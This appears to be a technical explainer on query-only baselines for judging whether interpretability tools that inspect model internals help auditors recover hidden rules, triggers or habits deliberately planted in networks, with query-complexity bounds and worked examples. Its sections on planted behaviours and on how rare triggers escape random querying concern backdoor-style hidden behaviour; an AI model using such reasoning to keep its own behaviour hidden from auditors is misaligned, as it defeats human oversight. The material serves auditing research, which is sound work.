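# Query-only baselines for testing whether model internals help recover hidden rules

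## Hidden rules, queries and the comparison that tests a look inside

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers adjusted during training. No programmer writes the rule it uses to approve a loan or label a photograph. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out such rules after training. Some of its methods only send inputs to the network and look for patterns in the outputs. Mechanistic interpretability also studies the numbers inside the network, which takes more computing and more of a researcher's time, and requires access that companies are often unwilling to give outsiders.

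Researchers test how much a network's internals help in recovering a rule by putting a known rule into the network, withholding it from the *analyst* who must find it, and comparing an attempt that uses the internals with one that does not. The withheld rule, called a *hidden rule*, may be a decision rule, a trigger or a habit. The analyst may be a person, team, program or AI agent. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pando*, a benchmark of language models with planted decision rules, that many tests of interpretability tools have left out the attempt without internals. A tool's score is hard to interpret without that comparison.

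### Weights, activations and gradients

The *weights* are the numbers set during training. They stay fixed while the network is in use and determine how it turns any input into an output. The *activations* are the intermediate values that the network computes from an input, so they change from one input to the next. A *gradient* is the rate at which the output would change if one input value, activation or weight changed slightly.

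A network with a single unit can illustrate all of these. Suppose it computes 2 × income − 3 × debt and approves a loan when the result is above zero. The weights are 2 and −3. An applicant with income 4 and debt 1 produces an activation of 5, so the network approves the loan. The gradient with respect to debt is −3, because raising debt by one lowers the result by three. Here the gradient equals the weight on debt, but in a network with many layers it generally doesn't match a single weight and also depends on the applicant, because the layers are nonlinear.

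Modern language models are transformers, a design in which each layer adds something to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write one layer (leaving out a rescaling step) as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step. The attention step $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ mostly moves information between positions in the text, while $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ transforms the numbers at each position separately. The weights are in $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$, and the $h$ terms are activations. Because the contributions add up, an analyst can ask how much each component contributed to the final answer. But the numbers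 are unlabeled, and a model may have billions of weights.

### Planting a rule

Researchers were planting changes in networks to test their interpretability tools before today's language models existed. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, described an "auditing game" that Olah's interpretability team at OpenAI was using. One researcher altered a network, perhaps so that it classified images containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher had to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. This restriction kept the focus on the tools, but it meant the game did not measure how much the second researcher could have learned by patiently studying the errors.

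Researchers now usually plant a hidden behaviour by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on examples of that behaviour. AuditBench, a collection from the AI company Anthropic, contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, worked at a much smaller scale. They trained small networks from scratch on simulated records of patients with bleeding around the brain, in which the risk of death climbed once a certain laboratory value passed 6. The laboratory value had no medical meaning, so medical knowledge could not reveal the rule. Before using a network, they checked that it had learned the rule with at least half of the planted strength, because failing to find a rule the network never learned should not count against a method.

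Zhong and colleagues trained the rule into the language model's weights. Writing it into the instructions that the model receives with each input would have been easier, but a tool could then have succeeded by reading the rule in the text.

Liu and Yang also trained networks on data with no planted relationship. Such a network is a *null model*, and an analyst who reports a planted rule in it has raised a false alarm. Null models matter because an analyst who always reports a rule will sometimes be right, and a test in which every model has a planted rule doesn't penalise always reporting one.

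How a rule is trained into a model affects how easily it can be recovered. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that how well interpretability tools work on "model organisms", which are models with a deliberately planted behaviour, depends strongly on the training objective, the behaviour, the model's architecture and how the training data was generated. Behaviours mixed into more realistic training were often harder to find than behaviours added in a separate round at the end. A tool's success on one set of model organisms is therefore weak evidence that it can find rules introduced in another way.

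### What each analyst can see

The terms for access come from software testing, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define them for AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With *black-box access*, the analyst can only send inputs and see outputs. A *query* is one input and the output it returns. Asking a language model to explain its own decision is also a query, because the reply is another output. With *white-box access*, the analyst can also read or compute with weights, activations or gradients. Casper and colleagues also include the right to fine-tune the model in white-box access.

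There are several levels of access between seeing only a model's answers and seeing all its internals. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) orders them from the final output to the raw scores behind it (the logits), then the last hidden layer, and so on back to the first hidden layer. The difference between seeing outputs and seeing logits matters when reading any comparison, because both are sometimes called black-box access. An analyst who can see that the model only slightly preferred "yes" learns more from a query than one who sees only "yes".

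Casper and colleagues put access to training data, documentation and source code in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. An analyst with the training data may find the planted rule there without studying the model. A comparison meant to isolate the value of internals must therefore give such material to both analysts or to neither. The same holds for computing tools. Liu and Yang let their language-model analysts run code in both conditions. The code could use a prediction function in both, but it could use the weights in only one.

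### Budget, baseline and uplift

The *query budget* is the number of queries an analyst may make or is given. How much those queries reveal depends on how they are chosen. In *adaptive querying*, the analyst chooses each query based on earlier answers; otherwise the analyst works from a fixed or random set. If a loan model treats applicants under 21 differently, ten random applicants may not include anyone that young. An analyst who suspects that age matters can test this with two applications that differ only in date of birth.

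The *query-only baseline* is the score that an analyst reaches with black-box access and a stated query budget. *Uplift* is the score that an equally able analyst reaches with white-box access, minus that baseline, on the same models. The analysts need to be equally able because, if a stronger AI system does the white-box analysis and a weaker one supplies the baseline, uplift partly measures the difference in ability between the two systems.

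In an invented example, a model approves or refuses loans based on ten facts about each applicant, and its makers planted a rule that uses three of them. Half of all applicants get a loan, so guessing scores 50%. An analyst studies the model's internals on ten applications, writes down a rule, and correctly predicts 80 of 100 decisions on unseen applications, a *held-out accuracy* of 80%. A second, equally able analyst sees only the same ten applications and the model's decisions, and reaches 75%. Comparing the first analyst only with guessing would therefore overstate how much studying the internals helped.

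The uplift is five percentage points. The first analyst beat guessing by 30 points, but 25 of those could be gained from the ten input-output pairs alone. The remaining five are uncertain, because with 100 held-out decisions each score has a standard error of about four points, and showing that the gap is real would require testing many models. If the second analyst received 30 applications instead of ten and reached 82%, the internals would have helped the first analyst less than twenty extra queries would have. Whether the internals are still useful in that case depends on how difficult or expensive it is to run more queries.

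A baseline also depends on the effort that went into it. Goyal and colleagues note that the best score their search finds for a given set of resources is only a lower bound, because an untried method might do better. Uplift is the difference between two such lower bounds, so it grows when researchers put too little effort into the baseline and shrinks when they use the tools poorly.

### The elicitation confounder

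*Elicitation* means getting a model to state or display its rule by prompting, without reading its internals. When black-box interaction is enough to recover the behaviour, an apparent gain from a white-box tool may reflect better elicitation rather than information from inside the model. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the *elicitation confounder*. Suppose a tool's output mentions debt, the analyst asks the model about debt, and the model spells out its rule. The tool gets the credit, though a plain list of questions might have drawn out the same reply.

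Their formal version puts a ceiling on honest uplift. Let $D$ be the record of queries, $V$ any explanation that the model has given, $W$ the output of the white-box tool, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. Write $A_0$ for the accuracy of the best possible predictor that has $D$, $V$ and $X$, and $A_1$ for the accuracy of the best one that has $W$ as well. Then

$$0 \le A_1 - A_0 \le \sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}{2}}.$$

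The term $I$ is conditional mutual information, which measures how much $W$ reveals about the decision to someone who already has $D$, $V$ and $X$. If $W$ reveals nothing more, the ceiling is zero, however striking the tool's output looks. The ceiling is loose, though, because it allows a gain of five points with only 0.005 nats of information per decision, compared with 0.69 nats for the toss of a fair coin.

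The inequality describes ideal predictors, which never do worse with more information. A person or an AI agent can do worse when a tool produces more output than they can handle. They can also do better when a tool clearly restates something the queries already implied, which an ideal predictor would not need. An observed uplift therefore does not show that the tool supplied new information.

A related problem affects tools that turn activations into sentences, in which a language model receives the activations of the model under study and answers questions about them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested whether the activations were needed. On some tasks, the descriptions appeared to add nothing to what the input text already gave, so good scores on those tasks are not evidence that the tool reads the model's internals.

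The remedy in both cases is to repeat the analysis without the internals, keeping everything else the same. Zhong and colleagues do this and give every analyst the same queries. They also control whether the model's explanations of itself are true, missing or false.

### Predicting, stating and locating

"Recovering the rule" can mean several things, and a method may achieve some without others. One is predicting the model's decisions on new inputs, which held-out accuracy measures. This doesn't require understanding the rule. A program that copies the decision for the most similar past applicant may predict fairly well without producing a rule.

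Another is to state the rule, for example "refuse when debt is above 40 and the applicant rents". Zhong and colleagues score this by comparing the input fields the analyst names with those in the planted rule, penalising both missing and wrong fields. Liu and Yang asked for a *surrogate model*, a simple formula that reproduces the network's outputs, and checked whether it contained the planted relationship. An analyst can name the right fields but predict badly because the cut-off is wrong. An analyst can also name the wrong field and predict well. If income and postcode go together in the data, a rule based on the wrong one will still predict well.

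Locating the mechanism is a separate task, which means finding the parts of the network that carry out the rule. These are often described as a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components and the connections between them. Behaviour alone does not show which parts these are. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, examined 30 small networks trained to track whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even. All 30 were 100% accurate, so they would have looked alike to an analyst who could only send sequences and read answers. The researchers then replaced the activations of chosen units with activations from a different sequence, and looked for the smallest set of units whose replacement made the output follow that other sequence more than 90% of the time. The set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

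White-box access does not guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) divide a mechanistic explanation into an algorithm (the "what") and its place in the network (the "where"). They trained a tiny network to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and searched exhaustively for explanations that met the field's usual criteria. Many circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit allowed several valid interpretations.

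A query-only baseline is directly relevant to predicting the model's behavior and stating its hidden rule, because an analyst without internals can attempt both. It is of little use for testing whether a tool has located the mechanism, because such an analyst cannot name even one component. A tool that gives zero uplift in prediction may therefore still have found the mechanism. A convincing circuit diagram also does not show that anyone can predict the model better than they could have from ten examples.

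### Microscope AI

The comparison matters especially for *microscope AI*, an idea that Hubinger reported from conversations with Olah. Developers would train a model to predict some body of data, study its internals to learn what it had picked up, and leave any action in the world to people or systems informed by those findings, rather than deploy the model as an agent. The benefit would come from the model's internals, not its output. Hubinger relates that Olah contrasted Google Translate, which returns translations, with an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the same approach as a route to scientific discovery, and Barez and colleagues point to chess and Go, where a trained model may hold solutions that its developers did not anticipate. All of this assumes that internals yield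 knowledge that is hard to get by other means. If a modest number of queries recovers the same regularity, the discovery did not depend on looking inside, though it would take a further argument to show that a microscope is unnecessary. The makers of a hidden rule can check both analysts' answers because they know the rule beforehand, whereas nobody knows beforehand what there is to find in a real scientific dataset.

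## How many queries it takes to recover a rule

The number of queries needed to recover a rule depends partly on how many rules the analyst has to tell apart and how often those rules disagree, regardless of the analyst's skill. Computer scientists have studied this number since the 1950s, and Angluin (1988) set out much of the vocabulary in *Queries and Concept Learning*. In that paper, a learner can ask whether a particular input belongs to an unknown set, which Angluin calls a *membership query*. If the set is all the applications that a loan model refuses, a membership query is a black-box query with a yes-or-no answer. A rule *fires* on an input when the answer is yes.

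### The counting bound

Suppose the analyst knows that the hidden rule is one of $N$ candidates. A run of $q$ yes/no answers can turn out in at most $2^q$ ways. If $2^q$ is smaller than $N$, at least two candidates produce the same answers, and the analyst cannot tell which of them is the rule. So

$$q \ge \log_2 N.$$

Adaptive querying does not lower this bound. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017), a survey of the field, gives a version that is only one query lower for analysts who pick queries at random and need to be right only three times in four.

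Suppose a model has ten two-valued fields (employed or not, renting or not, and so on) and a rule that fires when three of them have particular values. A rule that requires several conditions at once is a *conjunction*. There are 120 ways to choose three fields out of ten and eight ways to set their values, so there are 960 candidate rules. Since $\log_2 960 \approx 9.9$, an analyst needs at least ten queries to be sure of finding the rule.

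Ten is optimistic, though. Reaching it would take queries that split the remaining candidates roughly in half, and the first query cannot do that. Whatever application the analyst sends, it matches exactly one of the eight settings of any three fields, so 120 of the 960 rules fire on it and 840 do not. The answer is usually no, and an answer that the analyst could have guessed carries little information. Its average content is

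$$\tfrac{1}{8}\log_2 8 + \tfrac{7}{8}\log_2 \tfrac{8}{7} \approx 0.54 \text{ bits}.$$

If the analyst has to fix all the queries in advance, each one can provide at most 0.54 bits, so getting the full 9.9 bits takes at least 19 queries. Ten fixed queries provide at most 5.4 bits, however well the analyst interprets the answers.

Random inputs do worse than a well-designed fixed set. The 42 rules hardest to tell apart from the true one share two of its three conditions and disagree with it on only one input in eight. It takes about 52 random inputs to guarantee a 95% chance of eliminating every wrong candidate.

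### What adaptive querying saves

An analyst who has found one application that gets a yes can recover the rule by changing one field at a time. If changing "renting" to "not renting" turns the yes into a no, the rule requires "renting". If the answer stays yes, the field does not matter. Ten such queries, one per field, identify the rule. Nine are enough if the analyst knows that exactly three fields matter, because the last field follows from the others. Finding the first yes takes eight random inputs on average, so recovering the rule usually takes fewer than 20 queries in total.

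With ten fields, this is only slightly better than the minimum for a fixed set, but the advantage grows with the number of fields. With 1,000 fields there are about 1.3 billion conjunctions of three conditions, and the argument from 0.54 bits gives a minimum of 56 fixed queries. The adaptive analyst can use *binary search* instead of changing one field at a time. Starting from the application that got a yes, the analyst changes half the fields at once. If the answer becomes no, at least one of the changed fields matters; otherwise, a field that matters is among the rest. Ten halvings find one of the three fields, and 30 find all of them. Including the eight queries for the first yes, the total is about 38 queries on average.

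An analyst with enough computing power can apply the same idea to any list of candidates by always sending the query that splits the surviving candidates most evenly. Bshouty reports that this needs at most $\ln N$ times as many queries as the best possible strategy. Finding the best strategy is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

The hard part of recovering a conjunction is getting the first yes. A random input meets three conditions one time in eight but ten conditions only one time in 1,024, and the number of queries needed still grows exponentially when the inputs are chosen carefully. Bshouty and Costa (2017) give a short proof in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*. Suppose that every answer so far has been no and that the queries have missed one setting of some $d$ fields. The model's rule could be one that never fires or a conjunction that fires only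 at the missing setting, since both would give the same answers. To rule out every such conjunction, the queries must include every setting of every group of $d$ fields, which takes at least on the order of $2^d \log n$ queries, where $n$ is the number of fields.

For a rule with three conditions among ten fields, twelve inputs can meet this requirement. One such set is the twelve-run Plackett–Burman design, which engineers use to plan experiments. Twelve queries and ten single-field changes therefore recover the rule even in the worst case.

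### Rules that depend on a few fields, and decision trees

A conjunction is a very restricted kind of rule. The analyst may know only that the rule depends on at most $d$ fields, not how it combines them. Such a rule is called a *junta*. It might fire when exactly one of two conditions holds, or when any two out of three do. With at most three relevant fields out of ten, there are 26,632 possible rules, or 14.7 bits.

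The same twelve inputs also work here, in a procedure that Bshouty takes from Peter Damaschke. The analyst sends all twelve and looks for two with different answers. At least one field that differs between them must be relevant, and a binary search over the differences finds one such field in at most four queries. The analyst then looks for another pair among the twelve that agrees on every relevant field found so far but has different answers. When no such pair remains, all the relevant fields have been found, and the answers already collected give the rule's output for every setting of those fields. The total is at most 24 queries for any rule that depends on three fields.

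Decision trees are harder to recover. A tree checks one field, and the value there determines which field it checks next. A tree of depth $d$ checks at most $d$ fields for any one input, but different inputs can follow different branches, so up to $2^d - 1$ fields can matter. *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon, 2019) puts the minimum number of queries on the order of $2^d \log n$, as for conjunctions. The paper's randomised method runs in a reasonable time and uses about $2^{2d} + 2^d \log n$ queries, ignoring factors that grow slowly with $d$.

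The method first assigns the $n$ fields at random to a smaller number of groups and gives all the fields in a group the same value. If there are enough groups, the relevant fields almost certainly land in different ones, and the analyst can learn the tree as though each group were a single field. A binary search inside each relevant group then finds the relevant field. This is why adding fields requires few extra queries. Going from 1,000 fields to a million only doubles $\log n$, whereas each extra level of depth at least doubles the total number of queries. These formulas leave out constant factors, so they show how the number of queries grows but not how many a particular tree would need.

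### Rules that almost never fire

The counting bound can be far too low for a rule that fires on a single input. Ten two-valued fields allow 1,024 different inputs, so there are 1,024 such rules and the bound is ten queries, but the worst case is 1,023. Angluin's proof uses an opponent who has not yet settled on a rule and answers no for as long as possible. Each no eliminates only the input that the analyst just tried, so the opponent can continue until one input is left. Adaptive querying does not help, because the answers are the same whichever inputs the analyst tries. With 20 fields, the worst case is 1,048,575 queries.

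Even a simple rule can take many queries to recover. A *finite automaton* is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string depending on where it ends. Angluin considers an automaton that accepts just one string of $n$ zeros and ones. Each correct symbol moves it one step forward, and a wrong symbol sends it to a dead state it never leaves. The automaton needs only $n+2$ states, but finding the accepted string can take $2^n - 1$ membership queries. For $n = 20$, it has 22 states, and anyone who could read its list of transitions could find the string immediately.

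So a rule can take many queries to recover either because there are many candidates or because the candidates agree on nearly every input. Angluin (2001), in *Queries Revisited*, reviews several measures of the second difficulty. One of them, the *extended teaching dimension*, is the number of well-chosen inputs needed, in the worst case, to leave at most one candidate that fits a given pattern of answers. For rules that fire on one input in $N$, the worst pattern is "always no", which takes $N-1$ inputs. Bshouty shows that the number of queries must be at least this dimension, $E$, and at least $\log_2 N$. Since $2E\log_2 N/\log_2 E$ queries are always enough, the two measures together come fairly close to determining how many queries are needed.

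Many planted behaviours resemble the lock more than they resemble the loan rule, because a trigger sets them off and they are otherwise invisible. Suppose each random query has probability $p$ of containing the trigger. All $q$ queries miss it with probability $(1-p)^q$, so a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires

$$q \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

For $p = 1/10{,}000$ this comes to about 30,000 queries. With 10,000 queries the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 it is under 10%.

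The number of random queries needed to find a trigger depends on the distribution they come from. If the trigger is a particular sequence of five words and the analyst sends random words from a vocabulary of 10,000, each five-word query has a one in $10^{20}$ chance of matching it. An analyst who never sees the trigger in 30,000 queries has evidence only that it is rare among the kind of inputs sampled.

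### What it is worth to know the kind of rule

An analyst who knows something about what the trigger looks like can find it with far fewer queries than random sampling would take. Suppose the trigger is a single word from a known list of 10,000, and the model reacts whenever that word appears anywhere in the input. The analyst can put half the list into one input, see whether the model reacts, and keep halving the remaining candidates until only the trigger is left, which takes at most 14 queries.

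Statisticians call this *group testing*. Bshouty traces it to Robert Dorfman, who proposed in 1943 to screen American recruits for syphilis by testing pooled blood samples. Finding $d$ positives among $n$ items takes on the order of $d \log n$ adaptive tests. A fixed design that must never fail needs close to $d^2 \log n$, but one that may fail with a small probability needs only on the order of $d \log n$. Pooling assumes that the other items don't interfere. Bshouty mentions a variant with "inhibitors", items that hide a positive in the same pool. In a language model's prompt, 5,000 unrelated words could well have that effect.

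Knowing the direction of the conditions also helps. If the analyst of the ten-field model knows that the rule can require "yes" answers but never "no" answers, the application with ten yeses must trigger it. The analyst can then skip the search for a first positive and start changing single fields.

At the other extreme, the analyst may know nothing about the rule. Ten two-valued fields allow $2^{1024}$ possible rules, so the counting bound is 1,024 queries, one for each different input, and the analyst has to send them all. A program can do this in minutes, and the resulting table predicts the model perfectly, so the uplift in held-out accuracy at that budget is zero. The method quickly becomes impractical as fields are added, because 20 fields make about a million inputs and 30 make more than a billion.

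The table compares five kinds of rule on the same ten fields. A parity rule fires when the number of "yes" fields in a chosen group is odd or when it is even, depending on the rule.

| What the analyst knows about the rule | Candidate rules | Counting bound | Queries that always suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction of three conditions | 960 | 10 | 22 |
| Any rule on at most three fields | 26,632 | 15 | 24 |
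| Parity of some group of fields | 2,048 | 11 | 11 |
| Fires on exactly one input | 1,024 | 10 | 1,023 |
| Nothing | $2^{1024}$ | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Parity rules take the fewest queries to recover for their number of candidates, although they look like the most obscure of these rules. How hard a rule is to describe in words is therefore a poor guide to how many queries it takes. Every input divides the parity rules exactly in half, so any first query yields one full bit of information. The analyst can recover the rule with eleven queries chosen in advance: one with every field set to "no" and ten with a single "yes" each.

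A wrong assumption about the kind of rule can undo these reductions in queries without any warning. An analyst who assumes a rule is a conjunction and finds three fields that matter near one positive example will stop there. If the rule also fires under an unrelated set of conditions, the analyst may never send a query that shows it.

### Equivalence queries

Angluin's paper also studies an *equivalence query*, in which the learner proposes a complete rule and asks whether it is right. If it is wrong, the reply includes a counterexample, an input on which the proposal and the true rule differ. This makes a rare trigger easy to find, because if the learner proposes "the rule never fires", the counterexample has to be the trigger. If the learner may propose any set of inputs as the ones on which the rule fires, it can choose the inputs on which most of the remaining candidates fire. Any counterexample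 then eliminates at least half of those candidates, so about $\log_2 N$ proposals are enough to find the rule among $N$ candidates.

Learning an automaton efficiently requires both membership and equivalence queries. According to *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023), Edward Moore showed that no finite number of membership queries can identify an automaton of unknown size, because a larger automaton might behave identically on every string tried so far and differ on a longer one. Angluin later proved that a finite number is enough if the number of states is known, though that number is exponential in the worst case. Angluin's L\* algorithm, which also uses equivalence queries, needs only a polynomial number of queries. Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager report in *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning* that the best current algorithms use on the order of $kn^2 + n\log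 m$ membership queries and at most $n-1$ equivalence queries, where $k$ is the number of input symbols, $n$ the number of states and $m$ the length of the longest counterexample. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) contains computer-checked proofs of similar upper limits for binary search and for L#, one of the newer automata learning algorithms.

Kruger and colleagues illustrate L# with a coffee machine that needs two coins. The learner can insert a coin or press the button. It tries each once, gets no response, and proposes a machine with a single state that never responds to anything. The counterexample is coin, coin, button, which produces coffee. This shows that the machine is in a different state after two coins than at the start, where pressing the button did nothing. A further query shows that its state after one coin differs from both. The learner then tests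 where each action leads from each of these three states and proposes a second machine, which is correct.

An analyst of a real model has nobody to answer equivalence queries, because the people who planted the rule are withholding it. The usual substitute is to test a proposal on many inputs and treat any failure as the counterexample. Angluin calculates that a proposal that is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs passes $q$ random tests with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^q$. This is the rare-trigger formula with the proposal's errors in place of the trigger, so finding a rare error again takes the many queries that equivalence queries had avoided.

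Engineers who use these methods on real devices find that checking a proposal is the bottleneck. Vaandrager (2017), in *Model Learning*, notes that for a proposal with $n$ states and a device with $n'$ states and $k$ possible inputs, the tests may have to cover all $k^{\,n'-n}$ sequences of $n'-n$ inputs. With ten inputs, that is 1,000 sequences for three undiscovered states and a million for six. Without a known limit on the device's number of states, no finite amount of testing can prove a proposal correct.

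The methods have nevertheless worked on devices whose code the researchers could not read. In one project that Vaandrager describes, researchers recovered the protocols on bank cards from several countries, using between 855 and 1,696 queries per card, including tests. The resulting automata had four to eight states. Another project examined nine implementations of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, and found new security flaws in three. These systems are much smaller than a language model, and the researchers chose the input symbols by hand, which supplied much of the structure in advance.

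### Wrong answers and richer answers

The figures so far assume that the model follows its rule without exception, but a trained network may have learned the rule imperfectly. The counting argument extends to this case. Bshouty recounts a puzzle by Stanislaw Ulam, in which one person thinks of a number up to a million and another finds it with yes/no questions. Twenty questions are enough if all the answers are true. If one answer may be a lie, each number is compatible with $q+1$ strings of answers to $q$ questions (one with no lie, and one for each place where the lie could fall). So $2^q$ must be at least $(q+1) \times 10^6$, which raises the minimum to 25 questions.

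An analyst can remove errors by repeating a query if the errors don't recur. Suppose each answer is wrong 10% of the time, independently. The majority of five repetitions is then wrong less than 1% of the time, and an analyst who changes ten fields one at a time, with five repetitions each, has about a 92% chance of making no mistake. Repetition doesn't help if the network gives the same wrong answer every time. The analyst then has to vary fields that should be irrelevant and see whether the answer changes, which is awkward when the analyst doesn't yet know which fields those are.

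Recovering a rule takes fewer queries when each answer carries more than one bit. If the analyst can see the number that the earlier loan network computes, 2 × income − 3 × debt, a query with income 1 and debt 0 gives the first weight, and a query with income 0 and debt 1 gives the second. From approvals and refusals alone, the analyst can estimate the ratio of the two weights more and more closely but can never learn their size, because doubling both changes no decision. A language model that replies in sentences could in principle state its entire rule in a single answer. The bound of $\log_2 N$ applies to yes/no answers, so it doesn't limit what an analyst can learn by asking such a model to explain its rule.

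### Why good prediction is cheaper

To recover a rule exactly, the analyst must eliminate every other candidate, including those that almost always agree with the true rule and could be ignored if the goal were only prediction. The standard definition of learning a rule well enough for prediction, which Angluin takes from Leslie Valiant, is *probably approximately correct* learning. It requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the analyst's rule disagrees with the true one on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from the same source as the examples. For a rule that fires on only one string of $n$ bits, exact recovery takes up to $2^n - 1$ queries. Angluin shows that for fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, approximate learning needs a number of random examples that grows only in proportion to $n$.

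A sufficiently accurate guess must be exactly right when no two candidate rules agree too often. *On Learning and Testing Decision Tree* (2021) uses the fact that two different rules, each expressible as a tree of depth $d$, disagree on at least $1/2^d$ of all inputs. If the hidden rule is a tree of depth three, any proposed tree of that depth that is right on more than 87.5% of all possible inputs is therefore exactly right. At depth ten, the threshold is above 99.9%. Both figures assume that every input is equally likely. In real loan applications, some combinations of fields hardly ever occur, so a wrong tree can score above these thresholds.

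By the same arithmetic, an analyst can score highly without recovering the rule. An analyst who sends no queries and guesses that the three-condition rule never fires is right on 87.5% of inputs. The same guess scores 50% on a parity rule, as does a guessed parity rule that is wrong about a single field. For a trigger present in one input in 10,000, guessing "never fires" is right 99.99% of the time and has a 90% chance of a perfect score on 1,000 random held-out inputs.

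## When a model's internals can reveal more than queries

An analyst who has a model's weights and the code that runs them can work out its output on any input. If the number of possible inputs is finite, an analyst who can only query the model can get the same outputs by sending every input, given enough time and queries. The ten-field loan model, for example, has 1,024 possible applications. For predicting a model's outputs, then, the advantage of reading its internals is that it may take fewer queries or less computation.

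Access to a model's internals matters because querying every possible input is usually infeasible. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) has about $10^{94}$ possible inputs of twenty tokens. Reading a few weights can sometimes answer a question about every input. For example, if every weight leading from the postcode field is zero in a network that decides loan applications, the postcode never affects a decision. An analyst who can only query the network can show that changing the postcode made no difference in the cases tested, but proving that it never does would require querying every input, unless the kind of rule is limited in some way. In trained networks, the relevant information is usually spread over many weights, and extracting it can take a lot of computation.

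### How much a tool's output can add

Zhong and colleagues derive an upper bound on uplift in terms of mutual information, and the proof is short. The baseline $A_0$ is the best possible accuracy at predicting the decision $Y$, which is 0 or 1, from the query record $D$, any explanation $V$ from the model and the new input $X$. $A_1$ is the best possible accuracy when the predictor also has the white-box tool's output $W$. Both accuracies are averages over random models, queries and inputs. The uplift $A_1 - A_0$ is between zero and $\sqrt{I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)/2}$.

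The difference cannot be negative because a predictor is free to ignore $W$. For the upper limit, write $Z$ for $D$, $V$ and $X$ together, and $\eta(Z)$ for the probability that $Y = 1$ given $Z$. The best guess is whichever decision is likelier, and it is right with probability $\tfrac12 + |\eta(Z) - \tfrac12|$. The same holds for $\eta(Z,W)$, the probability once $W$ is known. Subtracting one average from the other gives

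$$A_1 - A_0 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big|\eta(Z,W)-\tfrac12\big| - \big|\eta(Z)-\tfrac12\big|\Big] \le \mathbb{E}\,\big|\eta(Z,W)-\eta(Z)\big|.$$

The gain is therefore at most the average amount by which the tool's output moves the probability. By Pinsker's inequality, each move is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. The average of the square roots of some numbers is at most the square root of the numbers' average, and the average divergence is by definition $I(Y;W \mid Z)$, so the gain is at most $\sqrt{I(Y;W \mid Z)/2}$.

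Suppose an analyst without the tool puts the chance of approval at 60% and so guesses "approve". The tool's output moves that chance to 90% half the time and to 30% the other half. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the average of 90% and 70%. The output carries 0.205 nats of information about the decision, which limits the possible gain in accuracy to 32 points. If the output moved the chance only to 65% or 55%, it would still carry some information, but accuracy would not improve because the analyst would guess "approve" either way.

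Rearranged, the inequality shows that raising accuracy from $A_0$ to $A_1$ requires at least $2(A_1 - A_0)^2$ nats of information per decision. The best tool that Zhong and colleagues tried raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on models not trained to explain themselves. If that were the true gain, the tool would have to supply at least $2 \times 0.047^2 \approx 0.0044$ nats per decision.

The true gain may not be 4.7 points, because $A_0$ refers to the best possible analyst and the measured baseline came from an AI system. A program that took a vote among decision trees consistent with the same ten answers scored 77.1% without using any internals, compared with the AI system's 75.0%. The margins of error overlap, but queries alone may well have been enough for about two of the 4.7 points. Even a tool that only counted how often each field's value occurred with approval in those ten answers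 would help an analyst who is bad at counting, although its ceiling is zero because its output is a function of $D$.

The bound also does not account for computation. If $W$ is the full set of weights, it determines $Y$, so the best predictor is always right. An analyst can match its accuracy by running the model on the new input, without learning anything about the rule. How much an analyst can work out from the weights in a reasonable time is a separate question. Computer scientists have studied a version of it for ordinary programs.

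### Programs that give themselves away

An *obfuscator* rewrites a program to make it unintelligible without changing what it does. The strictest version of this goal is a "virtual black box", a program from which anyone can efficiently work out only what they could have worked out by querying it. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. They constructed functions that no efficient analyst can learn from queries, even though any efficient program that computes one of them reveals its secret.

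The construction starts with two functions that share two long random strings, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The first returns $\beta$ on the input $\alpha$ and zero on every other input. The second takes a program, runs it on $\alpha$, and returns 1 if the result is $\beta$ and zero otherwise. An analyst who can only query the functions has practically no chance of guessing $\alpha$ or writing a program that the second function accepts, and so will almost certainly see only zeros, just as if the first function were zero everywhere. An analyst who has programs for both functions can feed the first program to the second and get 1. This works however thoroughly someone has scrambled the programs, because the analyst only has to run them. The full proof combines the two functions into one and deals with programs too long to serve as their own input.

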